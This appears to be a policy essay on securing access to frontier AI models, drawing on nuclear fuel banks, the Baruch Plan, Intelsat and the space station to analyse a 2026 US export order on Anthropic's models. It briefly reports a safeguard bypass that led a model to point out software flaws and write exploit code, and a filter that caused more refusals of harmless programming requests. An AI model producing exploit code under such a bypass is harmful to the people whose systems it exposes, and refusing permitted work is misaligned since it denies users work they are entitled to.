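Iran tried to secure its supply of enriched uranium by taking a stake in Eurodif, a company that France and several other European countries had set up to build an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. After Sweden withdrew, the Shah's government took its place in 1975 through a joint company with the French. Iran's indirect stake of about 10 per cent came with a right to a tenth of the output. Iran also lent $1 billion towards the plant.

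After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's reactors, stopped its payments and asked for its money back. Later it revived the reactor programme and wanted the uranium as well. France refused, saying the supply contract had expired. The two sides settled the money dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained an indirect shareholder in Eurodif but never received any enriched uranium from it.

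Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that their country must enrich uranium itself, but they leave out that Iran stopped honouring the contract first. Even so, the plant was in France, and a shareholder could not take uranium out of it without French permission. A foreign fund that owned a tenth of Anthropic would have been in the same position on 12 June 2026.

### The reserves at Angarsk and in Kazakhstan

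Governments returned to Eisenhower's idea of a fuel bank in the 2000s, while seeking an answer to Iran's argument. Two fuel reserves now operate with the IAEA's involvement.

| | Angarsk, Siberia | Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Open since | December 2010 | October 2019 |
| Owner of the uranium | Russia, until the IAEA asks for it | The IAEA |
| Quantity | 120 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Who paid | Russia | Donors, who gave $150 million |
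| Who may draw on it | IAEA members without nuclear weapons that accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear work and lose supplies for political reasons | IAEA members that accept such inspection, have no open case before the agency's board and cannot buy fuel elsewhere |
| Price | Market price, in advance | Market price, in advance |

Either reserve could fill a large reactor at least once. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett, gave a third of the money for the Kazakh bank. The United States gave almost as much, and the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan paid most of the rest.

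The rules for releasing the uranium matter more than the quantity held. The IAEA's director-general decides whether a country meets the conditions, without a board vote on each case, so a supplier that has cut a country off can't also block the release. For the reserve at Angarsk, Russia agreed in advance to issue the export permits. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with Russia and China to keep either from easily trapping the uranium there.

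No country is known to have drawn on either reserve, probably because several companies sell enriched uranium and most customers have never lost their supply for political reasons. A country that did lose its supply would also need a factory to turn the uranium into fuel rods that fit its reactor, and neither reserve includes one. The reserves could also be unused because they reassure buyers so well that nobody tests them, but this is less likely.

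The conditions also exclude the countries whose troubles were the argument for a reserve. India does not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites, so it could not have used either reserve for Tarapur. Iran has had an open case before the IAEA's board for most of the past two decades. A reserve is therefore most useful to countries in good standing with everyone, which are the least likely to need it. Some developing countries also suspected that guaranteed fuel would become an excuse to deny them enrichment, and eight members of the board voted against the Angarsk reserve in 2009.

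### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

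In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Officials wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

On Friday at 5.21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says he ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic would have to apply for each licence individually "until further notice" and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

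The order reached foreigners inside the United States because of a long-standing rule on "deemed exports". If an American company shows controlled technical drawings to a Chinese engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to China. Lutnick's department applied the same reasoning to the use of a hosted model. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only the use of the weights crosses a border, while the weights themselves stay in the country. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

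The order's coverage of every nationality is harder to explain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to require a licence worldwide. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

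The most likely explanation is that officials wanted the model offline and took the quickest legal route. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, describes export controls as the strongest tool the administration had at short notice and says officials gave no serious thought to the effect on allies. These controls restrict foreigners, so an order meant to address a domestic security problem ended up barring citizens of allied countries such as Canada and Denmark.

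### Why everyone lost access

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order more painful in the United States. That is possible, but Anthropic had few other ways to comply by the evening, because it had hundreds of millions of users and no record of their passports.

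Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried could produce the single attack demonstration in the Amazon report, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The company ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play the problem down. If the results are correct, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get from a Chinese model.

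Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. For some, switching involved more than selecting another model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised affected businesses to search their sales software, programming tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the two models. It also warned that they might need to check a substitute against their own rules and their promises to customers.

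Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

### The partial release and the end of the order

Two weeks of daily talks followed. Anthropic trained an extra filter that blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts to use the technique Amazon had reported, but also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. The company also offered the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and computing power for tests and research.

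On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 American institutions. Foreign governments and companies still had to wait. Washington had worried that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that the exemption did not cover Fable.

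He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after shutting it off.

Accounts of Mythos 5 after that date conflict. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that Washington partly relaxed the ban after a couple of months, while one American analyst wrote in October that controls on frontier models had only tightened since June. Anthropic's post of 30 June states that the export controls on both models had ended, which settles the legal point. Harris and Cho give the same date in their briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

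Not everyone who had lost Mythos got it back as soon as the order ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government over the other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. On 1 July the company added a line saying that access to both models was now restored, but did not say for whom. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) still described extending access to international partners as under discussion. So for at least a short period, foreign partners were waiting for Mythos even though no order barred them from using it.

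That informal control has outlasted the order, because the US government now reviews applications for Anthropic's least restricted tier alongside the company. A company can challenge an export order in court, and one of Anthropic's customers, an American legal technology firm with staff in Canada, had begun to do so in June. It is much harder to sue over an application that the government and Anthropic are still considering.

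### The allies' requests

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, and discussed a plan to let "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, three diplomatic sources told Reuters (GMA News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*). The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The plan would therefore have excluded China by design.

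President Macron led the talks and pressed for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took part. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the meeting that Europe and the United States had a mutual interest in ensuring that their citizens and companies "can safely use the best AI models", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. The G7 Research Group, which tracks summit commitments, thought the substance of Evian's digital commitments made up for their small number. But the trusted-partner plan did not become a published agreement on access.

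The Commission tried again a few days later. The United States wanted the EU to join Pax Silica, an alliance to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China, and Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign. His first request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that he went home without even an informal one. Before dropping its own objections to Pax Silica, France had received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. It got them because it could hold up EU membership, whereas Viola asked for his guarantee when the EU was ready to sign.

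In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, published on 7 July, the Commission warned that Europe risks remaining a user of systems "that others can suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Sevenard and Cook doubt that Europe can build its own systems quickly, given its electricity prices and the salaries its laboratories can offer.

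NATO leaders met in Ankara on the same day. European members had been demanding access to Mythos for cyber defence, and Washington had at first let only a few countries, including Britain, evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the official meetings to barely address the subject. They almost certainly did not settle it. Three months later Reiners was still asking Washington for a guarantee, and in November the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan was still calling for priority access for Australia and Britain, two of America's closest intelligence partners.

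France, which held the G7 presidency, also proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. This proposal was more modest because it didn't guarantee anyone access to a model. UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing Politico Europe, says that the French digital minister sought commitments at meetings in September and October. The United States would not join the other six G7 members in a statement. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried about bureaucracy. France published its own summary on 20 October and planned to raise the matter again in December.

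As of early December 2026, no ally was known to have obtained a guarantee of access that Washington could not revoke. On 1 December, Anthropic opened a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector (unwire.hk, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞*, 2026).

### Deliberate and careless cut-offs

Reiners thinks the June order was a hasty reaction to a security report and that Europeans misread it. He argues that an administration that wanted to pressure allies would have less self-destructive ways to do so than ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling. He wants Washington to guarantee access because European fear of a "kill switch" pushes customers towards cheap Chinese open-weight models.

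Leicht agrees that the order wasn't aimed at Europe but finds that more worrying, because a country can bargain with a government that wants something from it but can't do much about one that overlooks it. He still prefers access deals and mutual dependence if they can be made to work, but he also describes an alternative in which the EU, Canada and Australia would build a frontier model together, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited to join later. Members would have to commit most of the money and staff in advance so that Washington could not buy them off one at a time. He admits that readers may take the plan as proof that nobody will do it.

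Protection against a deliberate cut-off has to work without the supplier's cooperation, but a modest procedural rule could be enough to protect users against a careless one. If American law had required the Commerce Department to name the countries it was worried about, or to consult allies first, the June order would probably have been narrower. Even a narrower order might have shut everyone out, because Anthropic couldn't tell what nationality its users were. Identity checks like those Anthropic has since introduced for cybersecurity users would help, but they would also make it easier to cut off a single country.

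### Notice, and licences that need a cause

A notice period gives the user time to move to another model. In the repeated game, a supplier that must announce a cut-off months ahead also gains less from it, because the other side can stop its own contributions before the cut-off begins.

A year's notice makes sense for nuclear fuel supply between India and the United States, because reactors will need the same fuel next year. It would be excessive for AI, where 90 days' notice covers three-quarters of the time when access is most valuable if a frontier model stays ahead of free alternatives for four months. The supplier, however, will worry that a user could spend those 90 days distilling the model. A contract also won't make a government leave a model running for three months if it believes the model can be used to attack its power stations.

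A more realistic rule would treat the dangerous function separately. The supplier could block cybersecurity requests immediately but would have to give notice before ending any other service. The Amazon report concerned only software flaws, but translators and hospitals also lost access to Fable.

If a supplier can withdraw a licence only for a stated cause, the user can challenge the withdrawal before a judge or arbitrator. But the supplier state can still change the conditions, as the US Congress did in the fifteenth year of India's 30-year contract for nuclear fuel at Tarapur. The supplier state also decides what counts as a national security reason.

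Because models improve quickly, a supplier could also fully honour a licence for Fable 5 but deny the user the next model. Something similar may already have happened to a close ally. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* links to its later report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of the company's models. A useful licence would therefore have to cover whatever model the supplier offers to comparable customers at home.

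### Several suppliers

India's experience is the best argument for having more than one supplier. But India's suppliers, France, China and Russia, were independent of one another, while most of the leading closed models come from companies under US jurisdiction. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the US government had approved. A European bank with contracts with both OpenAI and Mythos's developer would have been protected against a failure at either company, but hardly at all against a cut-off by the US government.

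The other available suppliers are Chinese, and most European governments are trying to depend less on them. Chinese open-weight models are still the strongest protection, because nobody can switch them off. Competition from Chinese suppliers may also make cut-offs shorter. Keven Knight, the head of the security company Talion, told ITPro that the United States could not risk restricting Anthropic for long when a Chinese firm, 360 Security Technology, had just launched a rival to Mythos. He did not say how good the Chinese product was.

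A second supplier helps only if the user can switch quickly, so somebody has to keep the connections working and test the second model regularly. They have to repeat the tests whenever the ranking of models changes, which happens every few months, whereas a fuel buyer can leave a backup contract untouched until it is needed.

### Local computing power

A user state could also insist that the model run on computers in its own territory, but this would change little by itself. American export law applies to American technology abroad, and the June letter covered re-exports and transfers inside other countries. An American company would have had to comply at a data centre in Frankfurt just as it would at one in Virginia.

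Local computers are more valuable when the user owns them, because the owner can run any available model. They are also the closest equivalent in AI to a fuel reserve, because a chip stays useful for several years, through many generations of models. If a hosted model is withdrawn, the chip's owner can load an open-weight model the same day. The drawbacks are cost and American controls on chip sales, which restrict China most.

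A middle course is to make the supplier depend on the user's territory. Head Topics reports that Anthropic wants to train Claude models in Australia, one of a few countries it is considering for a second training site. If the site were built there, an American government would have to consider Australia's reaction before cutting off its access. But this protection would take years to build, and a poorer country could not offer a comparable site.

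### Weights deposited with a third party

Businesses that depend on a small software company sometimes ask it to deposit its source code with an agent, who gives it to them if the company fails. An AI supplier could similarly deposit a model's weights with a neutral body, which would release them to the user state after an unjustified cut-off. This remedy most resembles the bank in Kazakhstan. Sending the weights to a foreign body would be an export, and releasing them would be another, so Washington, as the supplier state, would have to permit both in advance, as Russia did for Angarsk.

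A deposited model keeps working after a cut-off, just as the uranium that reached Kazakhstan in 2019 will still run a reactor in 2039. A hospital could go on reading scans with it, but the model stops being better than what everyone else can download. Suppose the best free models trail the frontier by L months, and the deposited model was the best in the world u months before the cut-off. It then stays ahead of the free models for L − u months after the cut-off, or for no time if u is larger than L.

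The averages below assume that a cut-off is equally likely on any day between two deposits. They use Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models in general, and a lag of six and a half months in cyber skills.

| Supplier deposits its newest model every | Months ahead, general use | Months ahead, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 0.7 | 1.8 |

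A yearly deposit is therefore worth very little more than a collection of free models. A deposit every two months would have covered the whole June suspension with time to spare, but the depositary would then always hold something close to the world's best model, and every intelligence service would know where it was. The figures also depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. If Beijing's draft export rules stopped them, L would grow and a deposit would be worth much more.

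The hardest part would be deciding when to release the weights. A supplier may have a good reason to withdraw a model, and the depositary must not release one that its owner has recalled as dangerous. One simple test is whether customers in the supplier's own country can still use the model. If they can, the cut-off discriminates against foreigners and the depositary releases the weights; otherwise it counts as a recall. Under this test, foreign users would not have received the weights on 12 June, because Anthropic shut out Americans as well. They would have received them on 26 June, when American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 but allied governments did not.

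The test creates a new problem between rivals, because a state that wanted the weights more than the service could misbehave until the supplier cut it off, and then claim the deposit. The depositary would have to refuse users who had brought the cut-off on themselves, and it would need the power to investigate them. The fuel reserves deal with this by accepting only countries with a clean record. It is hard to write a similar condition that both the United States and China would expect to meet, because each already accuses the other of breaking into its networks.

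The two states could agree to a weaker arrangement, in which the depositary keeps the weights on its own computers and runs the model for the user during a dispute. A cut-off would then not immediately end service, and the user would not receive a copy of the weights. The depositary would need enough chips to serve a large country at short notice, and would have to use them for other work in the meantime. It would also need a site outside the reach of both governments, with its own electricity supply, and few countries able to host it would want the responsibility.

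## Owning and running a technology together

A depositary can help a user only after someone else has cut off the user's access. If states owned and ran a technology together, no single owner should be able to cut off the others. Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it no such protection, because the plant stood on French soil. Three American-led projects went further in sharing control. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1964 the United States founded Intelsat, a satellite organisation in which each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. In the 1990s the United States brought Russia into a space station that neither country could easily run alone.

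### An international owner for atomic energy

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its scientists expected other countries to build them soon. The United Nations had just set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose a system of control. To prepare the American position, the diplomat Dean Acheson turned to a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The group included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

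The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough. The same plants can serve both power stations and bombs, so an inspector would have to guess the intentions of the government running one. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and every dangerous plant, and to license national bodies to do the harmless work. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

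The authority would also do its own research, even on explosives, because it had to know more than any government that tried to cheat. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), it would spread its plants across several countries so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

*The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, reports that the consultants thought a government could still cheat by seizing a plant, but expected it to need about a year to build a threatening number of bombs. During that time, the other members could go to war with conventional weapons. The consultants also hoped to supply "denatured" uranium that would be useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible.

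President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it before he did so on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added penalties for violating the atomic treaty. Five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, can each veto UN Security Council decisions, but Baruch wanted no veto over these penalties. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, he argued that a state might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, too soon for a long debate. Yet the United States had itself insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter, because it would not let others order its troops into action.

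The Soviet Union defended the veto throughout. Some Americans thought Baruch should not have made it an issue. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. Wu adds that in 1947 the Soviet Union offered majority voting inside the control body "in appropriate cases". The offer might have moved the argument to a less sensitive question, but the Americans did not explore it.

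### Who gives up what first

Baruch said that control would come into effect in stages, but he gave no dates. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system, including the penalties, was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Committees would work out how to check compliance, each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay.

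Each proposal favoured the side that made it if the process broke down halfway. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would show foreigners where its uranium was while the United States still had bombs and the aircraft to drop them. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would lose its bombs while the Soviet Union kept a much larger army. Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime science for the government, had already warned Lilienthal's group that the United States had sent its soldiers home so fast that it now depended on the bomb.

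A made-up example shows why the order mattered. Suppose a completed agreement would leave the United States 2 points better off than no agreement, and the Soviet Union 8 points better off. If the process stops after the survey, the United States has gained 4 points from what it learned, and the Soviet Union has lost 4. If it stops after the United States has destroyed its bombs, the Soviet Union has gained 10 and the United States has lost 10.

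In Baruch's order, the United States would get a payoff of 4 by stopping after the survey or 2 by finishing, so it would stop. The Soviet Union foresees this and refuses to begin. In Gromyko's order, the Soviet Union would get 10 by stopping or 8 by finishing, so it would stop, and the United States refuses to begin. Both would prefer the finished agreement to none, but neither order produces it.

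Both concessions can be divided into five equal parts, with the two sides taking turns. After the first fifth of the survey, the United States has gained only 0.8. It can get 2 by finishing, so it gives up a fifth of its bombs. The Soviet Union is then 1.2 ahead, but it can get 8 by finishing, so it continues too. At every later step, each side still gains more by finishing than by stopping, so they complete the agreement.

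Real concessions were harder to divide. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and kept the number secret, so the Soviet Union could not have checked what fraction was gone. Anyone who sees a map of uranium mines immediately knows where to bomb, and a government can't take back what it has taught another about making bombs.

Lilienthal's consultants had not wanted to write about stages at all, because they thought doing so would signal distrust. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, wanted every step spelled out to show what position Americans would be in if somebody betrayed them. The consultants' report left most of the timetable to the negotiators, who never agreed on one. When Soviet delegates asked when the bombs would be eliminated, the Americans answered that this would happen once the safeguards gave everyone security.

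### Whether either side wanted agreement

At the end of December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the Soviet Union abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued until November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

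Stalin turned his bomb project into a crash programme in August 1945, and historians generally doubt that he would have signed any agreement that stopped it. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway examines the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the autumn of 1946. They took the talks seriously enough to add permanent inspection to the Soviet proposals after the Americans criticised its absence. But Holloway thinks they chiefly wanted to deny Washington any political advantage from its monopoly. He quotes Gromyko, who was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

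Views of the American side differ more. Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Lilienthal's group was sincere, but that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and carried on for propaganda. They also mention a harsher view, which they trace to the historian Shane Maddock, that Baruch designed his version as propaganda from the start. Wu more charitably describes officials who built a system they considered technically sound and gave little thought to whether Moscow could accept it.

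The Soviet Union would probably have refused even with a fairer timetable. But because of the order of steps in Baruch's plan, Stalin was never offered a deal that would have left him no worse off if it failed. The plan would also have required the United States to give up a weapon it could not replace. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

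### How the United States founded Intelsat

Communications satellites were much easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race to the Soviet Union but led in this one technology. President Kennedy wanted a worldwide system quickly, and officials feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private one that served only rich countries (Forethought, 2025). *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* offers the resulting organization, Intelsat, as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as the most capable people at nearly all mental work.

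Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962. Communications companies and the general public each held half its shares, and the President appointed three of its 15 directors. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of western European countries signed interim agreements setting up Intelsat. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat and managed the satellites for all the members.

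Intelsat's members paid for its satellites roughly in proportion to their expected use and earned a return on the money. They also paid for the calls they sent. In exchange, they could own their ground stations, use Intelsat's inventions free of charge and compete for its contracts. The first satellite went up in April 1965. By 1969 the system reached every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

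### Votes that followed telephone calls

Each member's share of the investment, and therefore its vote, depended on a forecast of its international telephone traffic. Very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, also counted, which raised the American share.

| Member in 1964 | Share of votes, per cent |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
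| Canada, Japan and Australia together | 8.5 |
| Other European members together | 9.9 |

The United States held 61 points and could pass routine decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including approving a budget, needed the American vote plus 12.5 points, or 73.5 in all. With Canada, Japan and Australia, the United States had 69.5, so it still needed a European member's support. Adding only France and West Germany to the American vote gave 73.2, just too few to pass a budget, while adding only Britain and France gave 75.5, which was enough.

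If the members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch after 60 days, it needed only 8.5 points beyond the American vote to pass. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans could delay a budget but not block it for good. Britain had 8.4, so its vote and the American vote were not enough on their own. No combination of members could pass anything important if the United States opposed it.

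New members could take no more than 17 per cent of the votes between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share, which started at 61 per cent, could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61). Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which could have fallen to 49.9 per cent, but it also reports that the United States was guaranteed a majority. In practice the members decided most matters unanimously.

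The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system, and because the agreements required everyone to renegotiate a few years later, when both sides expected the American lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and ended Comsat's management after a transition that lasted until 1979.

Major decisions of the new board needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their weight. A member with 40 per cent of the votes could still block a two-thirds majority by itself. The American share kept falling as other countries used the system more, and by the 1980s it was around a quarter, so the other members could reach two-thirds without the United States.

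Votes in Intelsat did not protect members that wanted their own satellites. France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie but had no rocket to launch it. The United States launched it in 1974 on condition that the two countries did not use it commercially. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

### A Western pool that rivals joined later

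Intelsat began as a pool within one bloc. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them and partly because poorer countries would want every country to have one vote. The Soviet Union also had little reason to join. Most of its long-distance calls were domestic, so a formula that based votes on international traffic would have given it very few.

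In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies, including Poland, East Germany, Cuba and Mongolia, founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small. Each member had one vote, so the allies could outvote the Soviet Union, but they could not replace it as the supplier of satellites.

The two governments did share satellites for one purpose, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. They had set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they agreed to move it onto satellite circuits. The United States arranged one circuit through Intelsat and the Soviet Union another through its own Molniya satellites, and each country built ground stations for both. Neither could cut the line by switching off its own system. The cost of a second circuit was small compared with the danger of losing contact in a crisis.

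China joined Intelsat in 1977, as its relations with Washington improved. The Soviet Union joined in 1991, months before it broke up, and Russia took its place. Both countries bought into a system that already worked, and their share of the vote was too small to change how it ran. Intelsat's circuits also gave them little military advantage over the United States, whose armed forces had their own satellites.

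Intelsat's members turned it into a private company in 2001. By then, other satellite operators and undersea fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business, and with the Cold War over, the United States no longer needed it to win friends.

### Russia's place in the space station

The United States had planned a space station with Europe, Japan and Canada since the 1980s. Costs rose so much that in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Later that year the Clinton administration invited Russia to join, which had years of experience running stations but very little money. American officials also wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home, so that they would not sell missile skills to countries such as Iran.

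The partners signed their present agreement in 1998 and launched the first module that November. Crews have lived on board since November 2000.

The American part of the International Space Station has the large solar panels that generate most of the electricity, and heavy spinning wheels that keep the station pointing the right way. The Russian part has the main engines and fuel. The station needs them because the thin air at that height slows it down, and without an occasional push it would sink and burn up. Russian thrusters also take over when the wheels reach their limit. Canada supplied a robot arm, and Europe and Japan supplied laboratories.

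Relying on Russia for parts of the International Space Station was expensive for NASA. Russia's money troubles delayed the crew's living quarters until July 2000, and NASA began building a substitute control module in case they never arrived. But after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, Russian capsules carried every crew to the station for more than two years. From 2011, when NASA retired the shuttles, until 2020, only Russia could take astronauts there.

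Each partner in the International Space Station owns the parts it supplied and keeps legal authority over them. Russia has full use of its own section. The other partners share the use of the rest in proportion to their contributions: NASA gets 76.6 per cent, Japan 12.8, Europe 8.3 and Canada 2.3. NASA leads the overall management, but the partners try to decide by consensus. A partner can legally leave with a year's notice.

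### The crises of 2014 and 2022

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the Americans send their astronauts up by trampoline and said Russia would not stay in the station beyond 2020. NASA kept buying seats in Russian capsules for around $70 million each, and Russia later agreed to stay until 2024.

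Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of the partnership. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. An American astronaut still came home in a Russian capsule that March. In July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats on their spacecraft without payment. Rogozin's successor announced within days that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028.

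Mutual dependence helps because it lowers T, the gain from breaking a deal in the repeated game. A government that leaves the station keeps only half of it. If R (the payoff when both sides cooperate) is 4, and T and P (the payoff when neither does) are both 1, the government is worse off in the first round after breaking the deal. It therefore stays even if it cares nothing about the future.

This protection weakens once a partner can replace what the other supplies. Suppose that staying is worth R in each round, and that leaving is worth Q in each round after a one-off cost C for the replacement. Q can be higher than R if a government sees political value in being rid of its partner. It gains by leaving if

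(Q − R) / (1 − δ) > C

With δ = 0.9, R = 4 and Q = 5, the left side is 10. The government stays as long as the replacement costs more than 10.

For the United States, C has been falling. America's SpaceX has carried crews to the station since 2020, and an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in June 2022. NASA has also hired SpaceX to build the craft that will bring the station down at the end of its life. An AI partnership could lose this protection much sooner, because a state may need only months to replace a partner's model.

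Russia also joined when its relations with the United States were good. The station is therefore evidence that dependence can keep partners cooperating after they become enemies, but much weaker evidence that enemies would agree to depend on each other.

### China's separate station

Chinese officials said in 2007 that they hoped to take part in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on joint work with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without special permission. The law's sponsor, the Republican congressman Frank Wolf, objected to Chinese spying and human rights abuses. The law covers only bilateral cooperation, but because NASA led the station project, it made Chinese membership practically impossible.

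China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and finished assembling it in late 2022. China had planned a station since 1992, so the law did not cause this. But if China had joined the shared station, it would have had something to lose from a breakdown in relations, and Washington would have had some influence over its work in orbit. Instead, China alone decides which foreigners may use Tiangong.

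### What a joint AI project would need

| Condition | Atomic authority | Intelsat | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable contributions | No, because only one side had bombs | No, but members paid in proportion to use | Roughly, in functions though not in money |
| Parts that are useless alone | No, because a plant would work for whoever seized it | Partly, because satellites need ground stations abroad | Yes |
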